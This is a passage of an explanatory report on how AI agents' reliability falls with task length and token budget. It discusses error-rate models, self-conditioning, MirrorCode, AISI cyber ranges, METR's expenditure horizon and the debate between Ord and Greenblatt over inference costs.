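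Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. That puzzle is also small, since n pairs and a boat have 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements by the count in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Three pairs therefore have 128, and the safety rule excludes many of those. Neither the token limit nor the length of the answer can explain this failure, so it is better evidence of a missing ability than the Tower of Hanoi result. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

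River Crossing is a poor test of length. With a two-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs, so almost every crossing has to be right. With a four-seat boat, any number of pairs can get across by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so no actor is ever apart from their agent. A puzzle with a hundred pairs and four seats is much longer than one with three pairs and two seats, but probably easier.

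### How a constant error rate can look like a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can drop sharply from one size to the next even if every move is equally easy. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% accuracy at eight disks corresponds to a mistake on 0.67% of moves, if mistakes are independent and equally likely at each move. The same rate predicts the following accuracy at other sizes.

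| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at nine disks. If its true success rate were 3%, a set of 25 responses would contain no successes about 43% of the time, so the observed collapse could occur without a sudden loss of ability. Plotting success against the number of disks makes the decline look abrupt, because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks.

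The constant rate is an approximation. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choice, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling doesn't fully explain its mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Both puzzles had the same rules and kinds of move, so the larger size may have made each move less reliable.

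### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to repeat these two operations.

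Nearly all of the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate considerably longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones were also close to perfect on a single step.

A simple formula explains why small differences matter so much. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never repairs a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has

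H = ln s / ln p

steps. At s = 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. A benchmark of single steps would record a gain of less than one percentage point, while the length of task the model can complete grows tenfold.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied how many were wrong. With an entirely correct history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models' error rate rose with the share of wrong answers in the history, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

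Larger models were better at handling a long history but no better at ignoring errors in it. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of these errors in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models that did not reason, deleting the earlier turns also reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

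If an early mistake stays in an agent's history, self-conditioning makes later steps in the same run less reliable than the first ones. A larger token budget may then be better used on a fresh run, or on continuing from a summary that leaves the mistake out.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one response. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. The last column converts the reasoning models' results to an error rate, assuming it is constant.

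| Model | Steps in one response at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

An evaluator who allowed only a direct answer would have found a ceiling of a few steps for models whose reasoning versions can do a hundred or more. Majority voting over several answers helped only a little, so serial scaling helped far more than parallel scaling in this task.

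Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail long, simple tasks because of errors in execution, which critics have mistaken for an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi result fits this explanation. Giving models the algorithm did not help, as would be expected if they already knew it. The explanation does not fit River Crossing. Adding numbers is also much simpler than most agent work, because a model can add them in any order and in groups, and never has to choose between several reasonable actions. However, Sinha and colleagues did observe self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks, including one set in a simulated online shop.

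### Harder steps inside a longer task

Sinha and colleagues explain one way a step can become less reliable later in a task. Zhao found that the total length also affects reliability, even in the early steps. In Zhao's experiment, the model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B made eight runs at each length on 100 such problems.

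Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Three repetitions with new problems gave falls of 9.5 to 14 points, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell 31.5 points when the length rose from 48 to 96 steps. The token budget could not explain Qwen3-8B's fall, since at most 2 of every 800 runs reached it.

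Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Giving it the 48-step lists while asking for only 24 results lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, although the lists added just 144 tokens. When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a long task can therefore restore accuracy, but in practice someone has to verify the intermediate result.

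### Budgets that models set themselves

A model may also give each part of a long task less thought. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into a single prompt. The questions were independent and graded separately, so an error on one could not make another count as wrong.

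Accuracy per question still fell. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it answered ten at once, and most of the smaller open models lost more. A loss of seven points matters a lot when every part of a job must be right. If each part has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten parts are right only 48% of the time.

Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so the models had room to think longer. Instead they spread their reasoning more thinly. If T(1) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question alone and T(k) the number it spends on the same question among k, then approximately

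T(k) / T(1) = k^m

with a median m of −0.54 across the open models and datasets. Ten questions together then get about 29% as much reasoning each as they would alone. Total reasoning still rises, but only by a factor of 2.9. The falling effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw is more extreme, because there the total itself went down.

The models shortened their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question. This did little harm on easy questions, because a model given one alone usually reasons for longer than it needs to. Most of the errors were on questions that took a lot of reasoning, where there was less excess to cut.

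Li and colleagues also tested whether shorter reasoning could cause the loss by cutting off the reasoning on single questions at a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the largest losses on the questions that needed the most reasoning. For the same reduction in tokens, accuracy generally fell more with the forced cut than when the model shortened its own reasoning, perhaps because the model can select what to leave out. The experiment therefore supports too little reasoning as a cause, but does not show that it accounts for the whole loss.

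This is a budget limit that no evaluator imposed. Raising the token cap would leave the score unchanged, and the plateau would look like a capability ceiling even though the model can answer every question. Asking the questions in separate prompts removes the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid the limit by handing its hardest steps to a subagent with an empty history, but they did not test agents.

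In three successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, reasoning per question shrank at similar rates. But the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy from the same reduction.

Self-imposed budgets do not explain all of Zhao's results. On the chain of calculations, Qwen3-8B generated more tokens per step in the longer task (195, compared with 144) but still made more mistakes. When the steps did not depend on each other, tokens per step fell slightly, from 54 to 48, as Li and colleagues would predict.

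### A half-life for agents

These experiments describe errors per step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's software tasks, where nobody can count the steps, by using human time in their place. He assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the work, measured by how long a person would take. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

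S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Success halves with every added half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

One number then determines the horizon at every success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one hour implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The 90% horizon would be 9 minutes and the 99% horizon 52 seconds.

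Ord compared this curve by eye with the results of six agents in METR's data. Overall, it fitted about as well as METR's own logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. The two curves are nearly the same for tasks close to the 50% horizon but differ for much longer ones. The table uses the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a logistic steepness of 1.

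| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 9% |

METR measured shorter 80% horizons than the constant-hazard model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reports that 80% horizons across models were between a sixth and a quarter of 50% horizons, compared with the predicted third.

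People fit the constant-hazard model less well than agents do. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which gives 0.4%, so the difference is larger than he suggests. He says this may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the data mix people of different ability.

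### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Later analyses fitted more flexible curves to agents' results and found that the hazard seemed to decline as tasks got longer. According to Zhao, Ord withdrew his hypothesis on this basis in February 2026 and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curves cannot support that conclusion either. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 10 minutes and 50% at 45 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is within METR's range. At four hours it is still 25%, while a constant hazard with a 45-minute half-life would give under 3%. The agent seems to become more reliable only because its successes at longer lengths come mostly from the tasks with the four-hour half-life. Ord mentioned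 this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated runs of the same task, which also help with token budgets, can help show whether the hazard is constant. Provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of half-lives, a constant hazard means that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the two short runs both succeed more often than the long run, the hazard rises during a task.

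Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older task suite, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. The newer suite gave weaker support, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. This interpretation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiment with the 24 shared steps found that this assumption can be false, which would make the hazard seem to rise when it does not.

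Synthetic tasks avoid part of the problem because researchers can set the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and compared three shapes for the decline in success with length. A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at each step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success held up until a certain length and then dropped. A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable first approximation for many repetitive tasks, but it does not always hold.

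### What error recovery would change

The constant-hazard model does not include a token budget, but it makes a clear prediction about one way in which extra tokens could help. Suppose a larger budget lets the agent find and repair a share r of the mistakes that would otherwise have been fatal. The hazard falls to 1 − r of its former level, and the half-life becomes

h′ = h / (1 − r)

For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the results would be as follows.

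| Mistakes repaired | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 19 minutes | 6% |
| 50% | 2 hours | 39 minutes | 25% |
| 80% | 5 hours | 1.6 hours | 57% |
| 90% | 10 hours | 3.2 hours | 76% |

Raising the share of mistakes an agent repairs from 80% to 90% doubles its horizon, as does raising it from zero to half. A modest improvement in an agent that already repairs most of its mistakes can therefore lengthen its horizon a lot. AISI measured a sevenfold rise in the 80% horizon between 2.5 and 50 million tokens. If repair alone explained that rise, the larger budget would have let agents repair about 86% of the mistakes that were fatal at the smaller one.

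The 50% and 80% horizons alone cannot confirm that explanation, because repair lengthens both by the same factor, and giving more tokens to an agent that was running out can do the same. The logs are more informative, because repair should leave a mistake followed by a correction in them.

Repair also has a limit, because an agent can only fix errors it can notice. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in 72% of failed runs. If agents used that evidence to repair every one of those errors, 28% of the fatal errors would remain, and the half-life would be about 3.6 times as long. Beyond that point, extra tokens would help only if the agent used them to gather new evidence, for example by running more tests.

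Steps that the model cannot do at all would have a different effect. If a quarter of the tasks at every length contained such a step, success would be 0.75 × 2^(−t/h), which stays below 75% even on the shortest tasks. The 50% horizon would still grow as the agent repaired more of its mistakes, but no budget would give it an 80% horizon.

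## Single projects that run for days

If an agent's chance of failure per hour were constant, it would rarely finish a project that takes people weeks. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would complete an 80-hour project about 3% of the time and a 680-hour project practically never. Yet agents have already rebuilt a program that would take an engineer somewhere between 80 and 680 hours. Evaluators now test projects of this size directly, with budgets of up to billions of tokens. A single run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so evaluators usually have only a few runs of each task.

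### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. The agent receives a working command-line program, its documentation and some example tests, and must write a new program that behaves identically. It can run the original on any input and see the output, but it has no access to the source code or the internet. The 25 programs range from small Unix tools to interpreters and bioinformatics software.

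Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent's version must reproduce the original output exactly on all of them. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The agent can run the other tests as often as it likes. The harness uses compaction. In the main study, runs had no time limit and a budget of 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs. That is ten times the budget AISI allows for its longest simulated attacks.

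The best-known success is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, the engineer would cost $12,000 to $102,000, so the agent cost at most about 2% as much. The success was also repeated. The MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 each.

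MirrorCode makes mistakes unusually easy to find, which may be why the constant-hazard arithmetic is so far off here. The agent can compare its program with the original on any input it chooses, so it can use a large token budget to find and fix errors. Few software projects come with a working copy of the finished product, so an agent that can rebuild gotree might still fail at a shorter job with a vaguer goal.

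The programs are open source, so the models had probably also seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some with them. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

### The programs that no model finished

Epoch AI announced the full benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led at launch with a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI updates its leaderboard regularly, so later models may have beaten these scores.

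Across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored above 99%. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the largest of the three size groups, but Clark quotes a passage that mentions successes on programs larger than gotree. Both can be true if those larger programs belong to the middle group, or if the successes include near-perfect runs.

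The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers the program essentially rebuilt, but the strict rule counts it as unsolved. With so many tests, even a tiny error rate matters. If each test independently had a 0.05% chance of failing, only 37% of runs would pass them all. Real failures tend to cluster in particular features, but a score of zero on such a task can still mean that the agent missed one detail.

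More tokens may or may not fix a near miss. Once the agent passes all the visible tests, it gets no signal that a hidden one still fails. To find the failure, it has to keep inventing inputs and comparing outputs, and it has little reason to do that if it has already judged the job done.

### A forecast about larger budgets

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Those results covered only four programs. On one of them, Pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, the runs used up to 1 billion tokens, at a cost of about $550, without succeeding. MirrorCode's developers thought a larger budget might well be enough.

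The full study tested this kind of expectation with a run on one of the largest programs that lasted 19 days and cost about $2,600. That is almost five times the cost of the Pkl run, so it probably used well over a billion tokens. But The Decoder reports that none of the largest programs was solved. If Pkl is in that group, the extra tokens were not enough to solve it either.

This result is only weak evidence against the forecast. The developers had not named a budget at which they expected success, so failure at any one budget could not prove them wrong. The full study also used newer models than the April one, and if one had succeeded, the improvement might have come from the model rather than the extra tokens. A better test would begin with a specific prediction, such as an even chance that Opus 4.6 rebuilds Pkl within 5 billion tokens, and then run that model several times at both budgets.

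A single long run is much more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under that protocol, but one failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 95%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%, an evaluator would need 29 failures in a row, which would cost about $75,000 at $2,600 per run. Even then, the result would apply only to runs of that length.

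A run can also reach its time limit before its token limit. Epoch AI's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per run but only seven days, so it would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through. At the Pkl run's price per token, $2,600 buys about 4.7 billion tokens. An agent that used that many in 19 days would use about 1.7 billion in a week and reach the deadline with more than 80% of its token budget left, so a larger budget would make no difference.

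Despite the unsolved programs, MirrorCode may not stay hard for long. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* quotes a comment from METR's side that agents seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while its developers were still building it.

### Two simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent attacks in many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested was also the first model to complete the 32-step range The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Every completion took at least 30 million tokens, so none of these models would have completed the range under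 AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million.

The first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at its cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further progress with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version plateaued at a high level and Sonnet 4.5 at a low one. With at most ten runs of 32 steps, one extra step in any run between 50 and 100 million tokens would have put a model's curve above their threshold for a plateau, so neither model can have completed any more steps in that range.

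Some runs of the newer Mythos Preview had already finished every step. The unfinished runs were stuck on a task that other runs of the same model completed, so starting new runs would probably help more than continuing these.

The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model. The earlier failure had shown only that one version of the model did not finish under AISI's protocol. AISI had warned against concluding from it that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network.

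The later success does not show whether the first version had reached a ceiling, because the two versions are different models. Results on this range alone also leave it uncertain whether the newer version is more capable. If the first version also had ten runs and the two were equally capable, all three successes would come from the newer version about 11% of the time. The newer version's better results on The Last Ones make a real improvement more likely. AISI notes that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model, so a limit reported for "Mythos Preview" could be out of date even while the model's name stays the same.

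### People and agents with the same money

Agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. RE-Bench, METR's 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, showed this by comparing the two as each received more time or money, and PaperBench found a similar pattern in 2025. Both used models that are now old, so it is unclear whether people still gain more from a large budget.

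METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tested newer models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In this test, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person's further speedup catches up with the agent's.

METR first estimated how much work people need to speed up the training. It interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together cut the training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and scaled up the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. By this estimate, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This rate stayed surprisingly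 steady while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

Six models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026. Each had 32 GPUs, up to five days and up to $10,000, and the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped early. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR checked them. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

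Those figures depend on careful checking, because measured training times vary from run to run. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will seem to improve even if all the variants are equally fast. With normally distributed noise, the best of 10 measurements beats the mean by 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. On a logarithmic axis, this looks almost like steady progress. METR therefore retested every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

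The contest's maintainer also reviewed the surviving changes and would have accepted those behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest were tricks tuned to the contest's exact finish line. Even the acceptable changes were mostly small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for training other models.

The horizon is very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work, as METR shows by varying it.

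| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the speedup at which the curves cross. For Opus 4.8 it is 0.12% in the first row, 1.3% in the second and 1.4% in the third. The agent's curve is nearly flat between the last two crossings, so the horizon there is essentially the plateau's height times the price of human work. This is also why METR thinks a cheaper harness would not change the horizon much, even though experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Halving the cost would bring the agent to the plateau sooner but would not raise the plateau.

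METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and they run out of those quickly. A second $1,000 run adds little because the agents mostly find the same ones again. People can find a wider range, so they keep making progress for longer. The March record already included some changes made by AI, which may have left less for the agents to find and shortened their horizons.

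Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. The gotree result fits this claim, since the agent finished the job for a small fraction of the human cost. The unsolved MirrorCode programs are weaker support. Epoch AI believes the most complex ones would take an engineer months, while $2,600 pays for only about 17 hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. An agent that failed after spending $2,600 might still have succeeded with a larger budget that was below the human cost.

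The old pattern still held on NanoGPT in July 2026, at least for agents working alone. METR did not test people working with agents, who might do better than people or agents alone. The newest models in the study were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggests that the latest generation could change the result. METR expects the crossing to disappear eventually. If an agent's gains shrink no faster than a person's, the agent stays ahead at every budget and has no expenditure horizon. METR writes that if this became true across all of frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated by many current definitions.

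## What the distinction changes in forecasts of AI progress

If agents fail long tasks because they run out of tokens, larger budgets or cheaper tokens will turn those failures into successes without a new model. If they fail because of a capability ceiling, more spending will not help, and further progress will require a better model or harness. Forecasters therefore need to know how much of the recent growth in time horizons came from spending more on each task, and whether that spending can keep rising.

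### What a tenfold price fall changes

Suppose a company has two software projects, and engineers would charge $20,000 for each. Tokens cost $1 per million. On the first project, an agent succeeds in half of its runs, but every run takes 40 billion tokens. The second project includes a step that the agent's model cannot do at any token budget.

| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 4 billion tokens ($4,000) | 0% | 0% |
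| Success with 40 billion tokens ($40,000) | 50% | 0% |
| Cost per success today | $80,000 | None at any price |
| Cost per success after a tenfold price fall | $8,000 | None at any price |

The price fall cuts the cost of the first project from four times the engineers' fee to less than half of it. The second project still fails, but for less money. Similarly, MirrorCode's 19-day run would cost $260 instead of $2,600, but it still wouldn't rebuild the program.

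With 4 billion tokens, the two projects look the same. Five runs of 40 billion tokens each would probably tell them apart, because there is only a 3% chance that all five would fail on the first project. Those runs would cost $200,000 today and $20,000 after the price fall, so the fall also makes it cheaper to find out whether a plateau is a ceiling.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, the first project's cost would fall to the engineers' fee in 7 to 10 months. The cost of reaching a given capability can fall even when the price per token rises. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens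 were nearly three times as expensive.

Much of the saving therefore comes from new models that do the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. The estimate also covers only tasks that some model can already do, so the second project has no price that could fall until a model succeeds at it.

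### Greenblatt's argument about larger tasks

Running an agent on a frontier task costs much more than it used to, and some forecasters conclude that progress will soon become unaffordable. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks this conclusion mixes up two reasons for the increase. Greenblatt points out that larger tasks also cost more when people do them, with an eight-hour task costing about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

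The next premise is that a model's cost also starts out roughly proportional to task length, so twice the money pays for a task about twice as long. Past some length, extra spending yields less and the model's curve flattens. Greenblatt expects a more capable model to stay on the proportional part of the curve up to longer tasks, and to do the same tasks for somewhat less money. The cost of the longest feasible task would then rise with each generation but remain the same share of what a person would charge.

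A gain is worrying when it comes from raising the agent's cost as a share of the human cost. Suppose people charge $120 an hour and an agent does one-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost. A successor that does eight-hour tasks for $48 still costs 5% as much as a person, so its cost doesn't prevent another such gain. A successor that needs $480 for the same tasks costs 50% as much, and another tenfold rise in the share would make it five times as expensive as a person.

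Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which case is more common. AISI's cyber results give Greenblatt's view some support. With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens per run, the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and the trend was steeper with a cap of 50 million. Rising token budgets cannot explain growth under a fixed cap, although newer models may have cost more per token or used more of the tokens allowed.

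### Ord's estimates of hourly cost

Ord had already proposed nearly the same measure in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, this hourly cost stays the same. Ord and Greenblatt therefore largely agree on what to measure but differ over what the data show.

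Ord used METR's August 2025 chart of time horizons against spending and marked two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point" is where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. A software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

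Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend, and expects practical use to fall further and further behind the headline horizons.

GPT-5 shows how quickly returns can diminish. It cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. Over that range, each doubling of the horizon took almost ten times the money. Greenblatt guesses that each doubling takes about eight times the money on the flatter part of the curve, in fields where answers are easy to check.

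The comparison between models is weaker because it covers only a few of them, and because METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the older o1, which may make them look several times too expensive. Grok 4 also tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much earlier model, for the lowest hourly cost.

Dividing a spending cap by a horizon can also overstate what tasks cost. Suppose an agent spends $1 for every hour a task would take a person, and succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. The eight-hour successes affect the fitted horizon, so the cap must be at least $8 to include them. Dividing $8 by the two-hour horizon gives $4 an hour, four times what the agent spends on any task. Kwa and colleagues found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, which is hard to reconcile with agents costing about as much as people.

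Ord replied in a comment on Greenblatt's post. He noted that in the early part of some curves on METR's chart, horizons grew faster than spending, perhaps as its fifth power, which strengthens the case for treating that part separately. But newer OpenAI models were not always cheaper than older ones at the same horizon, and even when a new model was better across the whole curve, its sweet spot could cost more per hour. Ord agreed that some inference scaling is harmless and some is a problem, but doubted that Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in the right place.

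Greenblatt answered that METR's curves do not show the best a model can do for a given amount of money, because METR took its results for smaller budgets from runs that had a large budget. Ord accepted the point. It weakens Ord's evidence for rising hourly costs, but it does not establish Greenblatt's proportional curves. Establishing them would require new runs by agents that try to do as well as possible on each budget.

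### What each view predicts for time horizons

Suppose the time horizons of frontier agents grow eightfold in a year, doubling every four months. If the agents still cost 5% as much as humans doing the same tasks, as Greenblatt would expect, then cost is no reason to expect the trend to slow.

Now suppose the share rises from 5% to 20% over the same year, and that doubling a given model's horizon takes eight times the money. The horizon h then depends on spending C as

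h = a · C^(1/3)

where a measures how good the model is. Spending equals the share times the hourly wage times h, so h grows as the square root of the share. The fourfold rise in the share accounts for a factor of two, and better models account for the other factor of four. At a constant share, horizons would have doubled every six months instead of every four.

If that continued, agents would cost as much as people about 14 months later. METR could keep measuring longer horizons by spending more, but the horizon that users could afford would then double only every six months. A forecaster can check for this by plotting horizons at a fixed share of human cost. That trend should be about as fast as the headline trend on Greenblatt's view, and slower on Ord's.

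*METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if Ord were right and time horizons went back to doubling about every seven months, as they did before 2024. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would have been on the slower trend. A spending boom can therefore end without undoing its gains, as long as users keep paying for the larger budgets.

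### How much of the gain came from spending?

Ord's other evidence concerns reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was built from the older one. Ord fitted a line to the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens, and read off its score at the older model's token count. The difference between the two models' scores at that token count is the gain from training alone.

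| Benchmark | Gain at the same token count | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These are short science and mathematics questions and a single pair of models, so the shares may be quite different for agents.

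A similar dispute arose over the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A critic argued that the recent acceleration was temporary because AI companies were scaling up expensive methods from a low starting point. The group replied that most of the relevant gains had not come from inference spending, and that it would assume slower growth if they had. It pointed to METR's curves for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which showed that GPT-4o would not have caught up at any practical budget.

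Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on which change one counts first. Suppose two models have the following horizons.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Newer model | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

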